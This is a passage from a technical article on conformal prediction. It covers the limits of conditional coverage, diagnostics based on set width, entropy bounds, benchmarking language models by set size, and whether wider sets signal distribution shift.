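A score can also change the width when the uncertainty hasn't changed. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider an input x and an output y that are independent standard normal variables, so x contains no information about y. The smallest region of the plane that holds 90% of the pairs (x, y) is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. Slicing the disc at a given x gives a prediction set for y that is 4.3 wide at x = 0, 1.6 wide at x = 2, and empty when |x| exceeds 2.15. Coverage is 97% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2. An interval 3.3 wide and centered at 0 would give 90% coverage at every x.

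Scoring by the joint density causes the problem here because it penalises rare inputs. The NLL of the correct model would give the same interval for every x. Both scores give intervals with 90% marginal coverage, so we cannot use that guarantee to tell which intervals have sensible widths.

Conditional coverage of 90% for every input would rule out the disc but, as mentioned earlier, no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. The argument behind the results of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman runs roughly as follows for classification:

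1. Choose an input x that has zero probability of recurring exactly, as with most photographs.
2. Take a region around x so small that a dataset of the available size almost never contains a case from it.
3. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only inside this region, where the true label is always some label y.
4. A method with guaranteed 90% coverage for each input must include y there at least 90% of the time in the second world.
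5. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method must also include y about 90% of the time in the real one.
6. This holds for every label y, so the set for x contains, on average, at least 90% of all labels.

With 1,000 labels, the average set would have at least 900 members. Vovk shows that, for real-valued outputs, the set has infinite length with at least 90% probability. Inputs that recur exactly are an exception, since a user could calibrate on earlier cases with the same input.

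In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask whether it is possible to achieve the weaker goal of at least 1−α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

A trivial way to achieve this is to aim for marginal coverage of 1−αδ. Misses then make up at most αδ of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group of size δ, that group's error rate is at most α. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the population, the user needs 99% coverage overall. If errors are normally distributed with constant variance, intervals grow from 3.29 to 5.15 standard deviations wide, and with heavier tails they can grow far more. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does essentially better than this.

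Useful guarantees become possible when the user restricts the groups. A few groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, are easy to handle with a separate threshold for each. Neighbourhoods of similar inputs are harder to handle. If the groups are all the balls in a space of d dimensions, the trivial construction is essentially the best available when d is at least 2n+1, where n is the number of labelled cases. With 1,000 cases, this rules out a better guarantee for inputs described by 2,001 or more numbers, and even a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000. Lei and Wasserman propose dividing the space into a limited number of regions and calibrating in each, which is more practical, but the guarantee then holds on average over the inputs in a region.

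*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* lists other relaxations, including coverage for each true label and a requirement that coverage errors average to zero under chosen weightings of the inputs. None applies to one new input in isolation.

Tibshirani and colleagues note that if outputs follow a straight line plus normal noise of constant variance, the textbook interval from linear regression has exact coverage at every x. Someone who trusts such a model can interpret an individual width, but the coverage guarantee comes from the model's assumptions rather than from conformal prediction.

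### Checking coverage by set size

No one can guarantee coverage for each input, but anyone with labelled test cases can look for signs that it is uneven. One common check groups the test cases by set width and measures coverage in each group. With a fixed threshold and no random component, width depends only on the input, so if coverage were 90% for every input, it would also be 90% at every width. A clear departure from 90% in one group therefore shows that coverage is uneven across inputs.

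In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, the hard inputs had wider sets, as they should, but coverage was 98% at width 1 and 82% at width 2. In the Gaussian example with τ = 2, an equal mix of inputs with σ = 1 and σ = 2.5 would fall into one group with widths near 2.9 and coverage of about 65%, even though the model is correct.

APS can err in the other direction. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) grouped ImageNet photographs by set size at a 90% target. APS sets with 101 to 1,000 labels covered about 97% of cases, so they were wider than their inputs required, and coverage in smaller sets was below 90%. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* attributes large APS sets in general to a network's estimates for very improbable labels, which are mostly noise. That is probably the reason here too. RAPS made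 the sets smaller, but when its penalty was strong, coverage in its larger sets was even further from 90%.

Coverage is hard to estimate when few sets have a given width. On OrganAMNIST, two versions of RAPS each gave more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 images. The correct label was in six of those ten sets for one version and four for the other. If true coverage were 90%, six or fewer would occur only about once in 80 samples of ten, so the shortfall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. An adaptive version gave more than one label for 1,244 images and had at least 94% coverage at every observed width. Part of that improvement came from higher overall coverage, 95.7% compared with 93.2%.

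Passing this check doesn't show that width tracks difficulty. A method that always returns five labels puts every case in one group, so it passes if it covers 90% of cases. The check can also miss a group of inputs with poor coverage if easier inputs have sets of the same width. It also helps to measure how often the model's top output is right at each width. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the top output is right 98% of the time at width 1 and 45% at width 2, so width separates the inputs well even though coverage differs.

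### Ambiguous tasks and ignorant models

Even when a set is wide because the model is uncertain, that uncertainty can have two sources. The task may be ambiguous, so that even a perfect model would spread its probability over several outputs (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may lack knowledge that more training data would supply (epistemic uncertainty). An ambiguous case may call for a second opinion or a more specific question, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for more data or a better model.

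A single predicted distribution cannot show whether the outcome is inherently uncertain or the model lacks knowledge. A model that correctly predicts a fair coin and a model that has not learned to distinguish two diseases may both assign 0.5 to each outcome, and their NLL sets are then identical at any threshold. Comparing several independently trained models can help. If half of them give one disease 0.99 and half give the other 0.99, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the models lack knowledge. If they all assign 0.5 to each disease, the symptoms may really be ambiguous, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on similar data can share the same gap in knowledge.

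Another approach is to compare set width with disagreement between people, as *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does for galaxies with jets visible to radio telescopes. Astronomers sort these galaxies by shape. Some grow dimmer away from the centre, some have bright spots at the far ends, and a few hybrids show one pattern on each side. No one can view a galaxy from another angle to settle a disagreement, so there may be no certain true label.

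The dataset had 1,256 images. Eight astronomers added 4,641 classifications, bringing the total, with the original labels, to 4.7 per image. The conformal method drew 100 labels for each calibration image in proportion to the astronomers' votes, built one prediction set from each draw, and took the union of the 100 sets. The score was one minus the model's probability for a label, so each of the 100 sets was an NLL set. For comparison, Walls and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They computed the entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread probability across the labels.

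| Uncertainty measure | Correlation with astronomers' disagreement | Correlation with the Bayesian network's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| One minus conformal confidence | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Conformal confidence is the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two. It can take more values than set size, which can only be 1, 2 or 3, but it didn't track the astronomers' disagreement any better. In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.30 means set size accounts for about 9% of the variation in disagreement. With a test set of about 157 images, a correlation of 0.15 is barely distinguishable from none.

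Walls and colleagues conclude that conformal sets and Bayesian entropy capture different parts of the total uncertainty. That may be true, but the weak correlations could also come from noisy measurements. Several astronomers said they chose the bright-ended class whenever the image was too blurred to judge. Many ambiguous galaxies therefore had unanimous labels, which hid the disagreement that set size was meant to match. The two methods also used different networks. But a 2025 study by Hagos and Lundström, which Walls and colleagues cite, also found only weak or very weak correlations between set size and human disagreement when it tested three conformal methods with eight models on several datasets.

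The galaxy sets were also very sensitive to the chosen coverage level. At 84% coverage, almost every set held one label. At 85%, a substantial share held two or three, and some had gone straight from one to three. This can happen when there is a gap in the calibration scores, so that a small change in α moves the threshold a lot. The images and the model's probabilities were the same at both levels, so the width of a set of three labels depended as much on the chosen α as on the galaxy.

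### Looking at all error levels together

This dependence on α is a reason to look at the p-values of all candidates, as Chau and colleagues do, instead of counting those above one level. Suppose α is 0.05 and label A has a p-value of 1 for each of two inputs. The other three labels have p-values of 0.04 each for the first input and 0.01 each for the second. Both prediction sets contain only A, although the competing labels are more plausible for the first input.

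Chau and colleagues compare such profiles by turning each one into a credal set, a collection of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution that gives each group of labels a probability no higher than the largest p-value in that group. If no label has a p-value of 1, they first raise the highest one to 1, since otherwise no distribution could satisfy the limits. For the first input, labels B, C and D have a total probability of at most 0.04, so every distribution in the credal set gives A at least 0.96. For the second, A has at least 0.99. These bounds aren't guaranteed for the individual input, because conformal p-values are valid only on average across inputs.

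The size of the credal set then serves as an uncertainty score. One measure of size is the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions in the set. It equals the second-highest p-value, which is 0.04 for the first input and 0.01 for the second. Conformal confidence in the galaxy study is one minus this value. Another measure, generalised Hartley, averages the base-2 logarithm of the prediction set's size over all error levels from 0 to 1. The first input's prediction set holds four labels at levels below 0.04 and one above, so its score is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. The second input scores 0.02.

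To test these scores, Chau and colleagues had image classifiers reject the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 90%. They computed the p-values from the probability score and treated empty sets as having one label when measuring set size. The table shows the best result among three coverage levels for set size, and the best among three simple measures of the model's original probabilities, such as its highest probability or entropy.

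| Images | Set size | Generalised Hartley | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 86.9% |

The full profile beat set size on all four datasets, by about 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, but its advantage over the model's own probabilities was clear only on ImageNetV2. With APS and two of its variants as the score, one minus the model's highest probability beat all five credal measures on average in every condition tested. Counting the labels in one set therefore discards information that is useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty, and the original probabilities often provide that information without any conformal step.

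In a second experiment, Chau and colleagues took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and used set size to try to separate familiar images from images in other collections. At 90% coverage, set size scored exactly 50%, no better than chance. This would happen if every set had one label after empty sets were repaired, because all the sets would then be the same size. At 99% coverage, set size separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with a score of 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for generalised Hartley and 85.7% for the entropy of the model's probabilities.

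For continuous outputs, the p-values alone may contain no information about the input. With absolute residuals, for every input, the p-value is 1 at the model's prediction and falls in the same n steps as y moves away. Chau and colleagues prove that the same holds for any score that can, for every input, take all values from the smallest calibration score upwards. A summary based only on how the credal set distributes probability over these p-values is then identical for all inputs. Standardised residuals also meet this condition, although their intervals vary in length. To distinguish inputs, the user has to measure the set in the units of the output.

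The theorem need not apply to the NLL of a normal distribution. The lowest possible value of this NLL is ½ ln(2πσ²), which rises with σ. When σ is large enough, even the model's most likely output has a higher NLL than some calibration outputs, so the highest p-value, called the credibility, drops below 1. At τ = 2, as σ grows past 1.79, the credibility keeps falling while the width shrinks towards zero. By σ = 3 the credibility is at or below α and the set is empty.

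## What does average width say about a model or a task?

Because the threshold is calculated from true outputs, the average width over a dataset can show how often a model is right, which the width of a single set at a fixed threshold cannot. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, on every question. If its top option is right 95% of the time, the probability threshold for 90% coverage is 0.7 and every set holds one option. If the top option is right only 70% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.1 and every set holds all four. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference in width comes entirely from how often its top option is right.

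### A limit on how uncertain the task is

The standard measure of a task's own uncertainty is the conditional entropy,

H(Y|X) = −E[log p(Y|X)],

where p is the true distribution. It is the average NLL that a perfect model would get. Entropy is zero when the input always determines the output, and it is ln 4 = 1.39 nats when four options are equally likely whatever the input.

Nobody knows p, so nobody can compute the entropy directly. Correia and colleagues show that prediction sets give an upper limit on it. They adapt Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that relates uncertainty to error rates. The argument imagines someone who sees the input and its prediction set and then learns the true output in two stages:

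1. They learn whether the set contains the true output. With an error rate of α, this resolves at most h(α) = −α ln α − (1−α) ln(1−α) nats of uncertainty.
2. They learn which output it is. This resolves at most ln|C| nats if the output is one of the |C| members of the set, and at most ln(K−|C|) if it is one of the other K−|C| possible outputs.

With a large calibration set, adding the two stages gives

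H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + (1−α)·E[ln|C|, given a hit] + α·E[ln(K−|C|), given a miss].

With n calibration cases, the factor 1−α in the middle term rises by 1/(n+1). The bound also requires α below 0.5 and coverage within both limits of the conformal theorem, so it can fail when many scores are tied.

With four options, α = 0.1, and two options in every set, the entropy is at most 0.325 + 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 1.02 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39. It reaches this limit if the two options in the set always have true probabilities of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each.

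Published results often give only the average width. Correia and colleagues derive a looser bound for this case, which for a large calibration set is

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α ln K + (1−α) ln(E|C| / (1−α)).

An average width of 2 now guarantees only that the entropy is at most 1.18 nats. With four options, once the average width exceeds about 2.5, the bound is above 1.39 nats, the maximum possible entropy, so it excludes nothing.

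Under the bound, narrow sets with valid coverage show that the task has low entropy, but wide sets may only reflect a poor model. For example, multiplication has zero entropy because each problem has one correct product, but a model that can't multiply needs wide sets to cover that product 90% of the time.

A model's average NLL is also an upper limit on entropy, because it equals the entropy plus a penalty for the model's errors. Correia and colleagues tighten this limit by using the gap between the probability a model gives its sets and their actual coverage. If the model gives its sets an average probability of 0.99 but they cover 90% of cases, the entropy must be at least 0.14 nats below the average NLL.

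### Information as a fall in width

If a model receives more information about each input, its sets should become narrower. Information theory measures the value of the extra information by the fall in entropy, known as Shannon mutual information. Zhang and Bates ask how closely the fall in average width matches the mutual information.

They start from the loss described earlier, with a penalty of 1 for each output in the set and 1/λ for a miss. With the best set, each output costs 1 if it is in the set and p(y|x)/λ on average if it isn't, whichever is less, so the lowest possible expected loss is

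H_λ(Y|X) = E[Σ min(1, p(y|X)/λ)],

with the sum over all outputs y. Zhang and Bates call this the conformal entropy. The amount by which it falls when the model receives an extra feature is the feature's conformal information, I_λ.

In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, someone who can't tell which kind an input is has to use the average probabilities, which are 0.715, 0.19, 0.0525 and 0.0425 for the four outputs. The value of knowing the kind depends strongly on the cut-off:

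| Cut-off λ | Conformal entropy, kind unknown | Conformal entropy, kind known | Conformal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 2.95 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 1.95 | 1.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.04 |

Averaging I_λ over all cut-offs between 0 and 1 gives exactly the Shannon information, which is 0.21 nats here. For an output with probability p, cut-offs up to p contribute p to the average of min(1, p/λ), and higher cut-offs contribute p ln(1/p). Summing over all outputs gives 1 plus the entropy, and subtracting one conformal entropy from another cancels the 1.

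The same calculation works for an imperfect model. If the model's distribution q determines the sets and p determines how often they miss, the loss averaged over all cut-offs is 1 plus the model's average NLL. The average NLL therefore gives equal weight to every cut-off between 0 and 1, while the average width at 90% coverage depends on just one. A set can contain more than ten outputs only if the cut-off is below 0.1, and those cut-offs make up a tenth of the range.

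In practice the user fixes α, and the cut-off changes when the model receives the extra feature. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the cut-offs without and with the feature, and ε₁ and ε₂ the actual error rates. Zhang and Bates prove that the fall in average width, Δ, satisfies

I_λ₂ − D₂ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₂ ≤ Δ ≤ I_λ₁ + D₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₁.

D₁ and D₂ are the extra losses from building sets with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Both are zero in the example because the model is correct. When the kind of input is unknown, the set is always {A, B}, with a cut-off of 0.19 and coverage of 90.5%. Knowing the kind reduces the average width by 0.5, to 1.5, with a cut-off of 0.37 and coverage of 90%. The theorem's limits on this reduction are 0.01 and 0.50, so the limits can be far apart even for a perfect model.

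The error-rate terms shrink on average as the calibration set grows. So for a perfect model with plenty of calibration data, adding a feature can't widen sets on average, and a blurred copy of a feature can't reduce width more than the original does. But a real model may use a new feature badly enough to widen its sets. Nobody can measure D₁ or D₂ without knowing the true probabilities, so a fall in width on real data reflects both the information in the feature and any change in the model's errors.

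Zhang and Bates tested the theory on 11 classification datasets: three simulated, four of tabular data and four of images. For the images, the base input was a blurred picture and the extra feature was the missing detail. Only the simulated datasets had known true probabilities. For the other eight, the calculation assumed no model error, so those results support the theory but do not strictly test it. Violations of the limits shrank towards zero as the samples grew. With many classes and few calibration cases, however, the limits were too far apart to be useful, and degraded features sometimes appeared to help more than the originals.

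Two features can also have nearly the same Shannon information but different effects on width. In one simulation, the first feature reduced width more at coverage levels above 60%, and the second did so at lower levels. Zhang and Bates then compared four rules for choosing features one at a time: largest fall in width, most Shannon information, largest gain in accuracy, and random choice. The table gives the average width of the NLL sets and the accuracy of the top label, both averaged over the selection process. Coverage was close to 90% throughout.

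| Rule for choosing features | Simulated data, 40 classes | CIFAR-100 images, 100 classes | Letters, 26 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in width | 2.24 (75.0% accurate) | 12.68 (46.6%) | 2.75 (75.6%) |
| Shannon information | 2.45 (76.7%) | 13.76 (45.8%) | 2.80 (75.8%) |
| Accuracy | 3.61 (76.8%) | 12.87 (46.7%) | 2.88 (76.3%) |
| Random | 3.05 (67.2%) | 14.24 (45.4%) | 4.46 (64.2%) |

The rule based on width was likely to give the narrowest sets, since it optimises width. More surprisingly, choosing features for accuracy on the simulated data gave wider sets than choosing them at random, although the top label was right almost ten percentage points more often. The 90% sets also depend on the less likely labels, and a feature that helps identify the top label may do little to exclude the others.

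### When average width can rank models

Average widths are comparable only if the models use the same candidates, score, coverage target and data. Adding candidates widens sets even when the score is random. At 90% coverage, the random score from earlier keeps an average of 3.6 out of four candidates, but 5.4 out of six. These figures are useful baselines for judging reported widths.

Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, explain why comparing widths requires using the same score. Expected width depends on where the threshold falls and how many candidates score below it, and changing the score can change both. With absolute residuals, every interval is twice as long as the threshold, so comparing widths amounts to comparing the models' 90th-percentile errors. With the NLL, models can't be ranked by threshold alone. Two of the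 faulty models in the earlier example had thresholds of 2.30 and 4.83 nats, but both had an average set width of 2.

The models should also have the same actual coverage, since a model usually needs wider sets to cover 95% of cases than to cover 90%. They should be tested on the same questions, because a model tested on easier ones will look more certain.

Even a fair comparison of average widths is not very informative when the models' top answers are right more often than the coverage target requires. NLL sets then mostly hold one output or none, and average width falls just below 1 for both good and excellent models. Dhillon and colleagues tested random forests with a 90% target and found an average width between 0.91 and 0.99 on six of ten classification datasets. A 99% target would separate strong models better, but it needs more calibration data.

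### Multiple-choice tests of language models

Multiple-choice questions give every language model the same short list of candidates, which avoids the problems of sampling answers. The early studies used models that are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from their widths, but the studies still show how to interpret such results.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. They used a score equivalent to the NLL and calibrated each subject separately. Average width tended to be larger in subjects where the model was less accurate:

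| Subject | Average width, 90% target | Average width, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random score | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last row comes from the noise baseline. In college chemistry and formal logic, the model's sets were no narrower than sets from random scores, so its probabilities were almost no help in eliminating options. The widths are much weaker evidence about the subjects themselves. Even for marketing, the bound based on average width only limits the entropy to about 1.35 nats, and the maximum possible is 1.39. Exam questions normally have one correct answer, so nearly all of this width reflects the model's lack of knowledge.

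Separate calibration matters when comparing subjects. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared models instead of subjects. They used five tasks with 10,000 questions each, half of them for calibration, and gave every question six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". They averaged widths over two scores, APS and the probability score, and over three prompts. They concluded that a more accurate model can be less certain. One of their examples is commonsense inference, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of an event:

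| Model | Accuracy | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 2.02 | 95.3% |
| Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.88 | 92.4% |

This comparison does not support the conclusion well. Qwen-14B's top answer alone would have covered about 91% of questions, meeting the 90% target with a width of 1. The reported sets are twice as wide partly because they cover more than they need to, and probably also because the average includes APS. With 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test questions, coverage should vary by only about 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 95.3% coverage. Tied scores or a departure from the standard procedure are more likely causes.

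Other pairs of models give better evidence. On document summarisation, InternLM-7B was more accurate than Falcon-7B (34% against 25%) but had wider sets (an average of 4.47 options against 3.92), with coverage between 90% and 91% for both. InternLM-7B's sets were also wider than the 3.6 options expected from a model that rules out the two added options and guesses among the other four. InternLM-7B may have given those two options too much probability, in which case part of the width comes from the design of the test.

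Ye and colleagues also found that larger models were not always more certain. Sets generally narrowed from Qwen-1.8B to Qwen-14B, but Qwen-72B had wider sets than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension and dialogue, despite being more accurate. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, widened the sets of Llama-2 models of every size. With the same prompts, it raised the accuracy of the two smaller models but still widened their sets. This may be because tuning made the models' probabilities less comparable across questions, which can widen sets even when the ranking of options improves. Ye and colleagues averaged their results over APS and the probability score, so we can't test this directly.

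For closed models, Ye and colleagues estimated each option's probability from 50 sampled answers. On MMLU, GPT-4 had an average width of 1.65 and GPT-3.5 had 3.05, both with coverage of about 90%. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Qwen-14B and Yi-6B, and the model with narrower sets was also more accurate. On free-form trivia questions with 20 sampled answers, Llama-2-13B had an average width of 2.40 and Qwen-72B had 2.63, but Llama-2-13B's sets covered only 84% of questions, compared with 89% for Qwen-72B's. The narrower sets are therefore not evidence that Llama-2-13B was more certain.

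A more recent study shows how strongly the list of options affects width. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested open and closed models on two sets of medical questions. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased width far more than removing key facts did. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions.

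They interpret the wider sets as greater uncertainty, but adding an option widens sets for other reasons too. At 90% coverage, the extra option raises the noise baseline by 0.9 options. A model that sensibly abstains also gives the original answer less probability. If that answer still counts as correct during calibration, the threshold rises, and all the sets can widen because the model is cautious. The smaller effect of removing facts is easier to interpret because the options stay the same. It suggests either that many questions remained answerable or that the models failed to detect the missing facts.

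Machcha and colleagues found that neither larger model size nor instruction tuning consistently improved abstention. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models, which don't provide the log-probabilities the method needs. A ranking by width can therefore omit some of the strongest models.

### How much average width varies by chance

A measured average width has sampling error from two sources. One is the sample of test inputs, and this error shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The other is the calibration sample, which determines the threshold. Because the same threshold applies to every test input, testing more inputs does not reduce this second error.

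Suppose prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the absolute residual. The ideal 90% interval is 3.29 wide. Across calibration samples, the standard deviation of the width is about 0.29 (9%) with 100 cases and about 0.09 (3%) with 1,000. Two equally good models, each calibrated on its own sample of 100 cases, would typically differ in width by about 12%. Higher coverage makes the width noisier because the threshold then depends on rarer errors. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation rises from about 3% of the width at 90% coverage to about 4% at 99%.

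In *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) define set stability as the variance of the average width across calibration samples. They point out that the usual measures of efficiency average over calibration samples, while a user normally has just one. The average width varies more between samples for methods that set thresholds from cases similar to the new input, because each threshold then depends on fewer cases.

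Dhillon and colleagues show how to estimate expected width without repeating the procedure many times. A candidate enters the set when at most k−1 of the n calibration scores are below its own. If each calibration score has probability F of being below the candidate's score, the candidate's chance of entering the set is a binomial probability. Adding these chances over all candidates and averaging over inputs gives the expected width. The user can estimate F from a single labelled sample, then calculate the expected width for any α and any calibration set size.

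The interval comes from shifting the estimate of F up and down by √(ln(2/γ)/2m), where m is the number of labelled cases and 1−γ is the confidence level. For 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, the shift is 0.039. The confidence level is guaranteed for simple scores such as the absolute residual, but not for the NLL and APS, because the interval then requires a further approximation.

Their results for Landsat, a collection of satellite measurements with six land types, show how much the noise depends on the score:

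| Score | Average width over 1,000 runs | Estimated interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the top label is right | 4.79 | 1.05 to 6.00 |
| One minus the label's probability | 1.02 | 0.96 to 1.10 |

The first score takes only two values, so the sets hold either one label or all six. The model's accuracy was close to 90%, and small changes in the calibration sample switched the sets between the two sizes. An average width of 4.79 means about three quarters of the runs returned all six labels, and a single run would have given a width of either 1 or 6.

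Calibrating and testing two models on the same cases makes their comparison more precise. If the same cases are hard for both models, their thresholds tend to rise and fall together, and much of the noise cancels in the difference between their average widths. Repeating the random split between calibration and test cases also helps, but every split reuses the same data. For example, the standard errors Zhang and Bates report come from ten splits of one pool of cases, so they don't show how much the widths would vary with a new pool.

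For tasks with few labelled cases, Min and colleagues propose using labelled cases from a related task to learn how scores depend on the input. Their method then estimates the threshold by averaging over many unlabelled inputs from the task of interest, and adjusts the estimate towards the scores of the few labelled cases available. Relying more on the related task makes width more stable, but coverage can move away from its target if scores depend on the input differently in that task.

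## Do sets widen when a model becomes unreliable?

Users often monitor average set width after they deploy a model, because they can compute it without knowing any true outputs. A monitoring guide from Amazon Web Services, for example, treats widening sets as a symptom of drift (a change in the data over time). The reasoning is that a model spreads its probability more evenly on unfamiliar inputs, so more outputs reach the cut-off and the average set gets wider.

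This kind of monitoring uses a frozen threshold, which the user calculates once before deployment. (A rolling threshold, recalculated as new labelled cases arrive, behaves differently.) With a frozen cut-off t = e^(−τ),

average width = E[number of outputs y with q(y|X) ≥ t],

coverage = P(q(Y|X) ≥ t).

Average width doesn't depend on the true output Y, which appears only in the formula for coverage. Width therefore can't change if the correct outputs change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a bank tightens its lending rules but receives the same kinds of applications. A model that predicts the bank's decisions returns the same sets as before, although many of them no longer contain the actual decision.

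Set width can change only when the inputs or the model's probabilities change. Whether it changes in the right direction also depends on what "unreliable" means. It can mean that the model's top answer is wrong more often or that its sets miss the true output more often, and either can happen without the other.

### When the reasoning works

In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, the cut-off was 0.30, the average width was 1.5 and coverage was 90%. Suppose that after deployment 90% of the inputs are hard, and the model still assigns every output its true probability. The average width rises to 1.9, coverage falls to 84%, and the share of inputs for which the top answer is right falls from 72% to 50%. Here the increase in width correctly indicates that the model has become less reliable, and the user can measure it without labels.

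The warning works because only the mix of inputs has changed and the model's probabilities are as accurate as before. For inputs unlike the training data, it works only if the model also loses confidence where it loses accuracy, and many models don't. Suppose a classifier has learned from inputs x between −2 and 2 that the probability of a label is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). It gives the label a probability of 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.999994 at x = 6, far outside its training range. A decision tree splits each feature into ranges and treats any value beyond the training data as part of the outermost range, so it is as confident about an extreme value as about a familiar one in that range.

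Even when a model does become less certain, its NLL sets can shrink, as shown earlier.

### The same cut-off with three possible answers

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 on every calibration question, and these probabilities are accurate. The top answer alone covers only 85% of questions, so a 90% target requires a cut-off of 0.10, which also lets in the middle answer. The table shows what can happen after the user freezes that cut-off:

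| Situation | Model's probabilities | Top answer right | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 85% | 2 | 95% |
| Overconfident model | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Uncertain, accurate probabilities | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 40% | 3 | 100% |
| Underconfident model | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 95% | 3 | 100% |

The overconfident model misses half the true answers, but its sets are half as wide as before, which can look like an improvement. The model with uncertain but accurate probabilities returns all three answers and never misses. Its wider sets are a correct sign that the top answer is less dependable, but they don't mean that coverage has fallen. The underconfident model returns the same sets even though its top answer has become more reliable, so width can't distinguish it from the uncertain model.

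### Noisy images

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kasa and Taylor as showing that coverage often degrades substantially on shifted images, across many vision models and types of shift. Testing whether set width reveals this loss requires measuring width and coverage under the same frozen threshold.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, report such measurements for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They set the threshold for 80% coverage on the original images, then changed the appearance of the test images and added noise. Their score is the NLL of a candidate label minus the lowest NLL among the other labels, so their sets differ from NLL sets but still depend only on the model's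 outputs. The last column below shows how wide the sets were when the threshold was set on labelled noisy images instead, which brought coverage back to about 80%.

| Images | Noise strength | Coverage | Width | Width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 72% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | 1.6 | 37% | 0.45 | 3.18 |
| | 2.0 | 24% | 0.41 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| | 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
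| | 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75% | 4.52 | 5.76 |
| | 0.5 | 67% | 4.95 | 10.34 |
| | 0.7 | 56% | 5.01 | 17.05 |

Sets widened with error only on CIFAR-100, where width rose by just 11% while coverage fell by 19 percentage points. To keep 80% coverage there at the highest noise level, the sets would have needed 17 labels instead of five. On CIFAR-10, the sets became slightly narrower as coverage fell from 76% to 30%, and on MNIST their width fell by almost half.

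The position of the threshold probably explains the difference. A good digit classifier is right more than 80% of the time on clean images, so every set holds one label or none, as in the earlier discussion of empty sets. Noise brings the top label's probability closer to those of the other labels, which empties more sets. On CIFAR-100, the model needed several labels to reach 80% coverage, so its threshold admits labels less probable than the top one, and more of them qualify when noise narrows the gaps.

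Scores that respond directly to the model's uncertainty support the claim better. Siahkali and colleagues also tested ECP, a method that rescales the scores using the entropy of the model's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 its average width rose from 0.95 to 1.24 as coverage fell from 77% to 39%. On MNIST the width rose from 2.01 to 3.21 as coverage fell from 99% to 80%, then slipped to 3.11 at the highest noise level, where coverage was 62%. A user watching the width would have noticed the first drop in coverage but not the second.

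### Calibrating on the model's own answers

Labels for new data are often unavailable, so Siahkali and colleagues study pseudo-calibration, which recalculates the threshold from new inputs and treats the model's top label for each as if it were true. They prove that, with their score, the expected width is then the same under any shift:

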